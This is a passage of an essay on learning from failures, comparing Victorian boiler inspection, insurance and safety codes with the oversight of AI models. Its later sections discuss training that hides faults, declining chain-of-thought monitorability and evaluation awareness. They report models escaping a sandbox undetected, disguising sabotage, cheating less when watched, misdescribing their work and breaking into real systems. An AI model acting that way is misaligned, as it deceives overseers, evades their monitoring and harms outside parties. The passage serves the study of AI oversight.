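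In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. By 1865 it covered more than 10,000 boilers. Fressoz reports that the company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it.

Most owners never saw one of their own boilers explode, so their experience taught them little about the danger. A company insuring 10,000 boilers could expect several explosions a year at the rates of the 1860s, and its inspectors could watch corrosion advance in thousands of boilers that had not exploded. It could then work out which boilers were most dangerous and charge more to insure them. British insurers based their premiums on size and, above all, age. They also had a motive to prevent explosions, because they paid when an insured boiler burst. Supporters of insurance for AI developers hope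 for a similar effect.

The company's financial motive to prevent explosions was weaker than it looks. On 10,000 boilers, those prices would bring in £8,500 a year for inspection and £1,500 for insurance. About two in every 10,000 insured boilers exploded each year, so the insurance money could cover claims of at most £750 per explosion. If the rate had risen to six, the company would have owed another £3,000, much less than the inspections cost. Inspection made business sense because owners paid for it separately. They had reason to, since an explosion could cost them far more than the policy paid.

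Some owners insured their boilers for a small sum, perhaps £100, just to get cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not bother to inspect. Inspectors could not order repairs. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told members of Parliament in 1870 that his company could only refuse to renew a policy. He knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results.

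It is hard to say how much safer inspection made boilers. Insured boilers exploded about a third as often as British boilers in general, but a parliamentary committee heard that the firms that paid for inspection were the careful ones, which would have looked after their boilers anyway. The national trend is stronger evidence. The explosion rate fell as private inspection spread from fewer than a fifth of British boilers in 1870 to about half in the 1880s. But makers were also changing from wrought iron to stronger mild steel, and drilling rivet holes had become normal practice, so inspection probably explains only part of the fall.

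### The British inquiry law

Members of Parliament introduced bills for government inspection in 1869 and 1870, but the private inspection companies opposed them and the sponsors withdrew both. A select committee then studied the question. Its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, and nine of its members represented Lancashire, where much of the inspection business was based. In 1871 the select committee rejected compulsory inspection because it thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify it, and that owners would feel less responsible for safety if somebody else inspected their boilers. It did recommend an official investigation of every explosion, fatal or not.

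Parliament adopted that proposal 11 years later, after a series of explosions, including one at Batley, Yorkshire, that killed 16 people. Under the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, a boiler's owner or user had to report an explosion within 24 hours to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, or face a fine of up to £20. The report had to give the working pressure, the part that failed, and the name of the body that last inspected or insured the boiler. The Board could send an independent engineer, or appoint a court that included an engineer and a lawyer. The court could enter buildings, summon witnesses and demand documents. It could also order anyone it had summoned to pay the costs of the inquiry. The Board had to publish the findings.

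The act greatly improved diagnosis but did not require anyone to change a boiler. It provided for neither regular inspections nor qualifications for boiler attendants. The Board's annual reports mostly described individual explosions and offered few general lessons.

Bartrip's figures show an average of 37 explosions a year from 1880 to 1882 and 39 from 1883 to 1885. Deaths fell from about 49 a year to 29, but they had been falling since around 1870, and 1880 was an unusually bad year. The new duty to report may also have added small explosions that earlier records missed. These figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the inquiries prevented explosions.

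Fressoz dates the first British safety regulations for industrial boilers to 1902. They probably came from UK Parliament's *Factory and Workshop Act 1901* (1901).

### Hartford and the Brockton explosion

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, brought the British combination of inspection and insurance to the United States. About 50 years later, Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection cost about half of all premium income. He argued that good inspection reduced claims, and that an insurer who tried to save money on it risked much larger losses.

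Inspection also produced a lot of data. Fitch reprinted figures from Hartford's journal, *The Locomotive*, listing 178,992 defects found in 1915, 22,077 of them dangerous. The defects included 28,715 cases of corrosion and 1,489 overloaded safety valves. Explosions were much rarer. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in 1881, gives Hartford's national count for 1880 as 170 explosions and 259 deaths. By recording defects as well as explosions, the company could learn from thousands of boilers that had not exploded.

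Hartford did not reduce the national risk the way the British insurers had. Fressoz reports that it failed to attract enough customers, and that many American boilers stood in forest sawmills with poor machinery and little supervision. Woodworking mills had more explosions than any other class of business in 1880. These boilers were also expensive to inspect. Fitch noted that inspectors in the South and West spent more time and money on each boiler because they had to travel between small, scattered sites.

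Even a careful inspector could miss a fatal defect. American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual pressure of 90 psi. The explosion killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the boiler room for no more than five minutes.

The most important American case was the boiler explosion at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on the morning of 20 March 1905. The explosion brought down part of the factory, where about 200 people were working, and fire spread through the wreckage within minutes. According to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), 58 people died and 117 were injured.

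Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since it was new in 1891, when it passed a water-pressure test at 150 psi. The boiler was 72 inches across with plates three-eighths of an inch thick, so the test put a stress of 14,400 psi on the plates, well below their breaking strength. An inspector examined the inside on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. The factory apparently did not use the boiler again until the day before it exploded. Investigators found the fusible plug unmelted, which ruled out low water as the cause.

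The boiler tore open along a lengthwise lap joint, a seam where one plate overlaps the other. A lap joint leaves the shell slightly out of round, so steam pressure pushes it towards a true circle and bends the metal beside the rivets. This bending repeats each time the pressure rises and falls, and it can start a crack where the two plates touch. The overlap hides the crack as it grows outwards, so an inspector cannot see it until it breaks through the plate or reaches a rivet hole. By then the plate may have lost nearly all its strength.

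Five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors, told the inquest that lap joints were prone to such cracks and that no known test could find them. The district attorney said that if anyone was morally responsible, it was the person who had devised this type of boiler.

Hartford had an interest in this explanation, because it cleared the company's inspector. *The Locomotive* acknowledged that there was no positive evidence of a crack at the time of his last visit, but the position of the tear, the unmelted plug and the state inspectors' evidence all fit the diagnosis. *The Locomotive* called lap-joint cracks well known, yet makers had kept using the joint and inspectors had kept looking for cracks they often could not see.

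### The Massachusetts rules and the ASME code

Massachusetts already employed boiler inspectors and required fusible plugs. After the Brockton explosion, its five-member Board of Boiler Rules wrote construction rules, which became law in 1908, according to Design World. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that the rules set pressure limits and included guidelines for rivets and fusible plugs. Cast-iron boilers could work at no more than 25 psi.

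Boiler explosions continued in Massachusetts. US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA* records 17 deaths from one in December 1910.

A maker who sold boilers in several states could face different rules in each. In 1911 the president of ASME, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler-making company, proposed a single code. The committee's chairman had served on the Massachusetts board, and ASME involved makers, users and government agencies in the work. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, filled 114 small pages. It dealt with the weaknesses that had caused earlier explosions:

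- **Design.** In shells more than 36 inches across, the lengthwise seams had to be butt joints. The edges of the plates meet instead of overlapping, and metal strips riveted over both sides hold them together. This keeps the shell round and removes most of the bending that starts a lap-joint crack.
- **Materials.** Boiler steel had to meet limits on strength and chemical composition, and the steelmaker had to test samples.
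- **Workmanship.** Makers had to drill rivet holes, or punch them too small and then enlarge them, which removed the metal that punching had damaged.
- **Testing.** Each new boiler had to pass a water-pressure test at one and a half times its working pressure, the same ratio as in the steamboat law of 1852.

The code also set the working pressure by a formula that allowed the shell a fifth of its calculated breaking pressure:

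working pressure = steel strength × thickness × joint efficiency ÷ (radius × 5)

Joint efficiency is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of the plate. For a boiler the size of the one at Brockton, made of steel with a strength of 55,000 psi, the formula gives 80 psi with Fairbairn's 70 per cent for a double-riveted lap joint, and about 101 psi with a butt joint of 88 per cent. Owners who paid for the better joint could therefore run the same boiler at a higher pressure.

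Lap-joint boilers already in use were a harder problem, because replacing them all at once would have been very expensive. The code bars them from high-pressure service once they are more than 20 years old, according to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery. This age limit would not have prevented the Brockton explosion, because that boiler was 13 years old.

The code had many opponents. Some engineers and company officials found it too complicated or too restrictive, and some makers objected to limits on pressure. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME in 1914 of promoting state control of boiler design and of trying to sabotage his company. Several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements for locomotives, which by then had a separate regulator, the federal Interstate Commerce Commission. Fitch reports that the commission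 had recently begun to require its approval for the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers, and that the number of explosions seemed to be falling.

ASME could not force anyone to follow its code. The code became binding in a state only when that state wrote it into law, and ASME counts 49 states that eventually adopted at least parts of it.

### British and American deaths in 1905

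In the paper that IEEE PSES reprinted, Leveson reported that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States. The American total was 27 times as high, but the United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate per person was about 14 times as high.

The year 1905 was also unusual. Brockton accounted for 58 American deaths, and *List of boiler explosions* gives another 66 on the naval ship USS Bennington. Leveson did not say what her totals covered, so the American one may not include those 66 deaths. The British total probably excludes naval deaths, because the inquiry law did not apply to government boilers, and UK Parliament's *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* kept that exemption when it extended inquiries to other ships. If the American total includes the Bennington, removing both disasters leaves 259 deaths, still more than 18 times the British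 figure.

Fressoz's figures for 1882 to 1892 allow a better comparison because they cover several years and account for the number of boilers. They appear to be yearly averages.

| Country | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Explosions per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| France | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| United States | 29 | 20 |

By this measure, American boilers killed about 12 times as many people as British ones. Explosion rates are harder to compare than deaths. British law required owners to report every explosion, and it defined boilers to include many vessels that only received steam from elsewhere. British totals may therefore include minor accidents that nobody recorded in the United States. The number of British boilers is also an estimate, because Britain never held a full census of them.

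A large gap remains after these corrections. Wider private inspection in Britain, together with the poor condition of many American boilers, is a more likely explanation than the enforcement of high standards, to which Leveson attributed Britain's improvement. Britain had no safety regulations for factory boilers until 1902. Fitch also blamed the rapid growth of American industry and a national habit of hurrying.

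### Why effective rules took so long

In 1817 a committee of the House of Commons recommended inspecting the boilers of passenger steamships. It argued that Parliament had a duty to act when "ignorance, avarice, or inattention" put the public in danger. The proposal failed because the government had no engineers to carry out the inspections. Parliament did not regulate passenger steamships until 1851. For factory boilers, compulsory inquiries came in 1882 and safety regulations in 1902. Recorded explosions killed 1,510 people in Britain between 1820 and 1869.

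Lack of knowledge explains only part of this delay. Engineers still had much to learn about boilers, but the 1817 committee had already identified inspection as a remedy, and others kept asking for action. According to Electric Scotland, after an explosion at Bolton killed 14 people, apparently in 1845, the inquest jury wanted Fairbairn's report sent to the Home Secretary so that Parliament would consider the subject.

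One obstacle to regulation was that Britain already had thousands of boilers in use by 1817. Making owners rebuild them would have been impractical, and exempting them would have given their owners an unfair advantage over competitors. Owners also resented the idea of government inspectors in their factories and argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that boiler explosions were the other's responsibility. Private inspection gave both departments a reason to delay acting, although it covered only a minority of boilers.

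Public pressure was weak because the deaths were spread across many industries and most of the victims were working people. Even in the 1860s, explosions killed only about 70 people a year, far fewer than mining did. Trade unions did not take up the issue until the mid-1870s, and they emphasized certifying boiler attendants more than inspecting boilers.

The courts gave owners little reason to spend money on safety. An injured worker usually could not win damages if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident, and few workers could afford to sue. One boiler-maker told the select committee that nobody seemed to suffer much except the people who were hurt. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 made it easier for workers to claim. Union leaders supported the inquiry law two years later partly because official findings of neglect would help workers make these claims.

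France avoided most of this delay by acting when it had only about 200 engines and few owners to oppose the rules. But its scientists had to write the rules before they had seen how French boilers failed in everyday use. They focused mostly on how makers built boilers and too little on how owners maintained them. The government did not make internal inspections compulsory until 1880.

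## Observable failures

A failure is observable if someone able to act on it detects it before many more systems share the fault. Detection by British insurance inspectors was not enough, because they found dangerous boilers but could not order repairs. Late detection is not enough either, because makers keep repeating the fault in the meantime. Boiler-makers repeated a fault one boiler at a time, but an AI developer runs many copies of the same model, all with the same faults from their first day.

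### Visible harm and visible hazard

The weakness that led to a boiler explosion was often hidden, like the crack inside the lap joint at Brockton. People could still learn from explosions because they exposed these weaknesses. A boiler burst suddenly, in a known place, and left torn plates that an investigator could measure. Proof tests and internal inspections later let people find some weaknesses before an explosion.

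Leaded petrol was a much harder case because both its hazard and its harm were difficult to see. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The first injuries were obvious. In 1924 several American workers who made or handled the additive died of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that wider use might create dangers its short study could not detect. Sales resumed, and most of the world's petrol came to contain lead.

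Evidence of the slower harm took decades to appear. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people in industrial countries carried far more lead than was natural, so the levels doctors considered normal were a result of pollution. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

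In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth used leaded petrol as an example of a problem that laboratory testing could not reveal. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and the public use of leaded petrol was in effect that test. He called the problems "nonobvious", though doctors had long known that lead was a poison, and some of them objected to the additive in 1925. But they could not point to visible harm among ordinary people. A child whose test scores were a few points lower looked like any other child, and once everyone was breathing lead there was no unexposed group for comparison.

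Some AI failures may resemble leaded petrol more than boiler explosions. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argued that many of the most serious failures look like ordinary operation, build up over a long time, and weaken people's ability to catch errors. For example, someone who gets a series of good answers from an AI system may start to check less. They can then come to rely on the system more than its record justifies, and severe errors may be too rare to correct this. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is.

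Inspecting boilers and petrol did not change how they behaved, which helped investigators. A boiler plate corroded at the same rate whether or not an inspector was due, even if the crew tidied up for his visit. AI models are different because developers train them on people's judgements of their behaviour, so looking for faults affects which faults remain. A model can also behave differently when it detects a test.

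### How training can hide problems

Wentworth explained the effect of training with a story about a software company. An executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can do this by fixing errors, or by writing software that fails without reporting anything. The dashboard improves either way, but customers may run into as many errors as before.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI models, creates a similar incentive. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. Training removes many of the faults that raters notice, because these lower the score, but faults that raters overlook don't lower the score, and a fault that makes an answer look better than it is can raise it.

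Suppose, for example, that a model has 100 faults, raters can notice 80 of them, and training removes nine-tenths of those 80. The model now has 28 faults, 20 of which raters cannot notice, so the hidden share has risen from 20 to 71 per cent. Raters who used to find 80 faults and now find 8 may think the model is ten times safer, although it still has just over a quarter of its original faults.

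In this example, training doesn't hide any faults that raters could see before. Wentworth also made the stronger claim that training can turn noticeable problems into unnoticeable ones. If 10 of the 72 faults that seemed to disappear had only become harder to see, the model would have 30 hidden faults instead of 20. His argument doesn't require a clever or deceptive model, because people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake and training favours those mistakes.

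One objection is that companies often reward staff for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth agreed that organisations hide problems, and said that these often come to light only after a disaster. He argued that humanity survived those disasters because twentieth-century technology could hardly have wiped it out. He thus concedes that society can recover from hidden problems if the eventual disaster is small enough.

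Research on chain of thought, the visible reasoning a model writes while working on a problem, supports the stronger claim. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training might make this reasoning less informative. Developers may penalise a model when a monitor objects to its reasoning, or accidentally let graders see the reasoning. Even grading only the final answer may affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both. The paper adds another cause, rewards that do not match what the developers wanted.

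### Internal states, monitors and unseen audits

Wentworth thought RLHF was the only alignment method that made problems less visible. Developers can also look for problems in other ways, which may reveal what human raters miss.

One approach is to read a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular ideas, such as being tested. Raters never see these patterns, so training a model on raters' approval puts less direct pressure on it to disguise them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this approach on Claude Mythos Preview to measure the model's unstated awareness of being tested. Researchers still have to interpret the readings, and developers who trained a model to produce reassuring ones would repeat the executive's mistake.

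Developers can also monitor what a model does while it works, commonly by having another AI model review its actions and reasoning and raise an alarm. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors work better when they read the reasoning than when they see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Rein (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, observed in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI agents in recent incidents had been fairly bad at hiding what they did and left plenty of evidence in logs. In a case he cited, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. He warned that such evidence is useful only while agents cannot tamper with the systems that record it.

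An audit that was not part of a model's training is like an exam with unseen questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An audit like this becomes less useful if the developer retrains the model until it passes, because the audit is then part of the training.

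Training can also make problems easier to see. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their answers, measured by how much the reasoning reduced uncertainty about the answer. No monitor was used in this training, so the models could not learn to satisfy one. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through earlier training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. This is good evidence against the idea that training must hide problems. It is weaker evidence about misaligned models, because reasoning can predict an answer without revealing why the model prefers it.

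### The decline of visible reasoning

Visible reasoning has been one of the most useful sources of evidence about AI failures. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it promising but warned early that it might not last. Visible reasoning helps only if a model needs to write down its plans and cannot easily choose what to leave out.

The second condition still looked fairly secure in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning text. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted that many foundations of AI oversight would erode unless developers intervened.

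By December AISI had evidence that this was happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes results from its pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures.

The first test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss a plan the model never needs to write down, and the range of such plans seems to be growing.

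They also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble doing it over tens of thousands of words. This experiment measured how well models can omit content when told to, not how often they omit it in normal use.

In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed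 the most complex actions.

AISI concluded that monitoring still works, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. In the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added that some properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

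Developers reported the same trend. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes. Working at OpenAI, they studied the same two abilities that AISI had tested: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. The first ability improved as models got better at predicting text during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of writing. Researchers measure this skill by perplexity:

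perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. If p is always one-tenth, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Some changes to model design also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

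Wang and colleagues cautioned that the two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they still expected monitoring through visible reasoning to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that lower perplexity is linked to stronger unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, the loss of visible reasoning comes partly from the same progress that makes models more useful, so developers cannot treat it as an isolated defect.

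### Awareness of evaluation

The AISI study also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere, so Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of testing affected what Mythos 5.2 did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of testing to a specific choice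 or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

The 43 per cent and AISI's 96 per cent do not conflict, because they measure different things in different tests. cheema objected that Anthropic had not estimated how much the model's awareness of evaluation changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the safety results. Anthropic had acknowledged part of this problem in August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that awareness of evaluation might be more common than the company believed.

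A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour may change when it is told that it is being tested. The task offered an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs. It cheated in 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

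The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice called the results very tentative. The added sentence might also have acted as a reminder to behave well, rather than as information about being watched. But other results from the same researcher point to a similar problem. On tasks designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. On tasks less recognisable as traps, it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. In some runs it misdescribed its solutions so plausibly that peralice at first thought the grading software had raised a false alarm.

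A newer model may misbehave less often in tests because its training improved or because it recognises the tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about which of these explained its successors' better behaviour. Historians also argue about why steamboat explosions became rarer after 1852, but they don't have to consider the second possibility, because a boiler can't recognise an inspection.

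### Who can observe AI failures

Users can observe failures that affect something they can check, such as a program that crashes or a file that disappears. They are much less likely to notice a plausible wrong answer. They also see little of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of developers' documentation, found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of the reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default.

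Users who cannot see a model's reasoning can miss serious failures. In tests that placed models partway through an act of sabotage, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases. It frequently tried to disguise this by presenting its work as harmless while reasoning about sabotage, so the failure was visible to testers who read the reasoning but not to a user who saw only the finished work. Users who do notice a fault can report it or stop using the model, but they cannot correct it for everyone else.

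Developers can observe far more, because they hold the logs, the full reasoning and the internal states. They can also retrain or withdraw a model. But they still have to search their records for failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

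The evidence of the January incident was in the company's own records for seven months before anyone saw it. OpenAI was also late to detect what its agents were doing to the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Automated review makes such delays less likely, but a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it is checking. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) pointed out that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models.

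The public mostly learns what developers, testers and victims disclose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Outsiders sometimes find failures themselves. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) noted that independent researchers had discovered a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems months after it happened.

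Attacks of this kind are the AI failures most like boiler explosions, because they damage something outside the developer's control and the victim has a reason to investigate. Developers can also observe many failures that harm nobody, if the agent leaves a record and somebody examines it in time. It is much less certain that anyone can observe a model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, or can tell that people are gradually losing the ability to catch a model's mistakes. In either case, millions of people could be relying on the system before anyone had clear evidence of the fault.

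## Frequent failures

People may learn very little from a failure that happens only once, even if everybody can see it. After the Moselle exploded, nobody could tell from that one wreck whether excess pressure, low water or weak plates usually caused explosions. Marten could compare causes because he had hundreds of cases to sort. A cause behind one failure in 20 has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 60 failures, and it has to appear several times before anyone sees a pattern.

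Frequent failures also make it easier to tell whether a remedy works. If explosions fall from two a year to one after a remedy is introduced, the drop could be due to the remedy or to chance.

### Exposure and the Poisson distribution

A count of failures means little without the exposure, the amount of use that produced them. The unit of exposure matters too. According to Langlois and colleagues, steamboat explosions killed 0.117 people per million person-miles in 1852, while American cars killed 0.105 per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s. These rates are not directly comparable, because a car carrying two people covers two person-miles for every vehicle-mile, so the car rate would be lower if measured per person-mile. The steamboat figure also excludes deaths from snags and fires.

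Even at a steady rate, the number of failures varies from year to year by chance. If failures happen independently of one another, the Poisson distribution describes this variation:

chance of exactly k failures = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here λ is the expected number of failures, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The typical deviation from λ is the square root of λ. With 16 explosions expected in a year, the typical deviation is 4, so any count from 8 to 24 would be unremarkable.

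Steamboat explosions fit this model fairly well. From 1846 to 1852, the yearly counts on the western rivers were 6, 15, 17, 10, 16, 10 and 16. The average is about 13 a year. The model predicts a standard deviation of 3.6 for that average, and the actual standard deviation was 4.2.

The number of deaths is a poor measure of how often boilers explode, because one explosion may kill nobody or a hundred people. From 1853 to 1854, deaths rose from about 10 to about 114, while explosions rose only from five to about ten. Even the rise in explosions may have been due to chance. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, 15 explosions would be split at least that unevenly about three times in ten.

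### The drop in 1853

The fall in explosions after the 1852 law is much harder to attribute to luck. In 1853, passengers travelled 1,607.9 million miles on the western rivers and crews 686.7 million, or 2,294.6 million person-miles in total, and there were five explosions. Langlois and colleagues projected a rate of 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles without the law, which would have meant about 21.8 explosions that year. If explosions followed a Poisson distribution with that mean, the probability of five or fewer would be about 2 in 100,000.

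The projection behind that figure looks high, because no year before the law had more than 17 explosions. It came from a formula fitted to scattered data, so the figure is less overwhelming than it would be if the projection were exact. The table repeats the calculation with lower rates.

| Rate assumed for 1853 | Expected explosions | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Projection from the trend before the law | 21.8 | 2 in 100,000 |
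| Actual rate in 1852 | 18.0 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Actual rate in 1846, the lowest before the law | 11.9 | 2 in 100 |

Five explosions would have been surprisingly few even at the lowest of these rates. Something made boats safer around the start of 1853, but the calculation cannot show whether it was the law or the new feed pumps.

### How many failures it takes

Often people have to judge safety from a record with no failures in it. Suppose a device has the same small chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

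(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent that completes 1,000 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. The rule also assumes somebody notices every failure. If overseers catch only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

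*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that nobody would develop an autonomous car without taking many other precautions. Those precautions give some confidence in the car before its first mile, and the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. This is a more realistic way to reason, but the conclusion then depends on how good the earlier evidence was.

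Showing that a remedy worked takes failures, not just an absence of them. Suppose engineers count failures before and after a change, over equal exposure. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halved rate, and accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none. If the change did nothing, each failure is equally likely to fall in either period, like the toss of a fair coin. If it halved the rate, two-thirds of the failures fall in the earlier period. The number of failures needed to tell these two coins apart is roughly:

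N = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 68

The multiplier 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. Each multiplies the spread of a single toss of the corresponding coin. Rounding up to a total that splits two to one gives 69 failures, 46 before the change and 23 after.

At 16 explosions a year on the western rivers, collecting that evidence would have taken about three years before a change and three years after it. At the six or so a year that followed the 1852 law, a fair test of the Evans safety guard would have taken nearly eight years before and nearly eight years after.

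These methods are useless for an event that a society expects once a century. Counting 46 such events would take 4,600 years, and testing the remedy would take another 4,600. Even bringing the upper limit on the rate down to one a century would take 300 years without an event. A decade without an event is very weak evidence that the rate is low, because it would happen 90 per cent of the time if the rate were one a century and 37 per cent of the time even if it were one a decade.

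A single British or French boiler of the 1860s would have exploded only about once in 1,700 years, but engineers could still learn from explosions because thousands of boilers were running at once. AI agents can run in even larger numbers, so a failure that happens once in a million runs would happen about once a day if people started a million runs a day. But running more copies does not help people learn about a failure that would affect a whole society, because there is only one society to observe.

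### Whether small failures predict large ones

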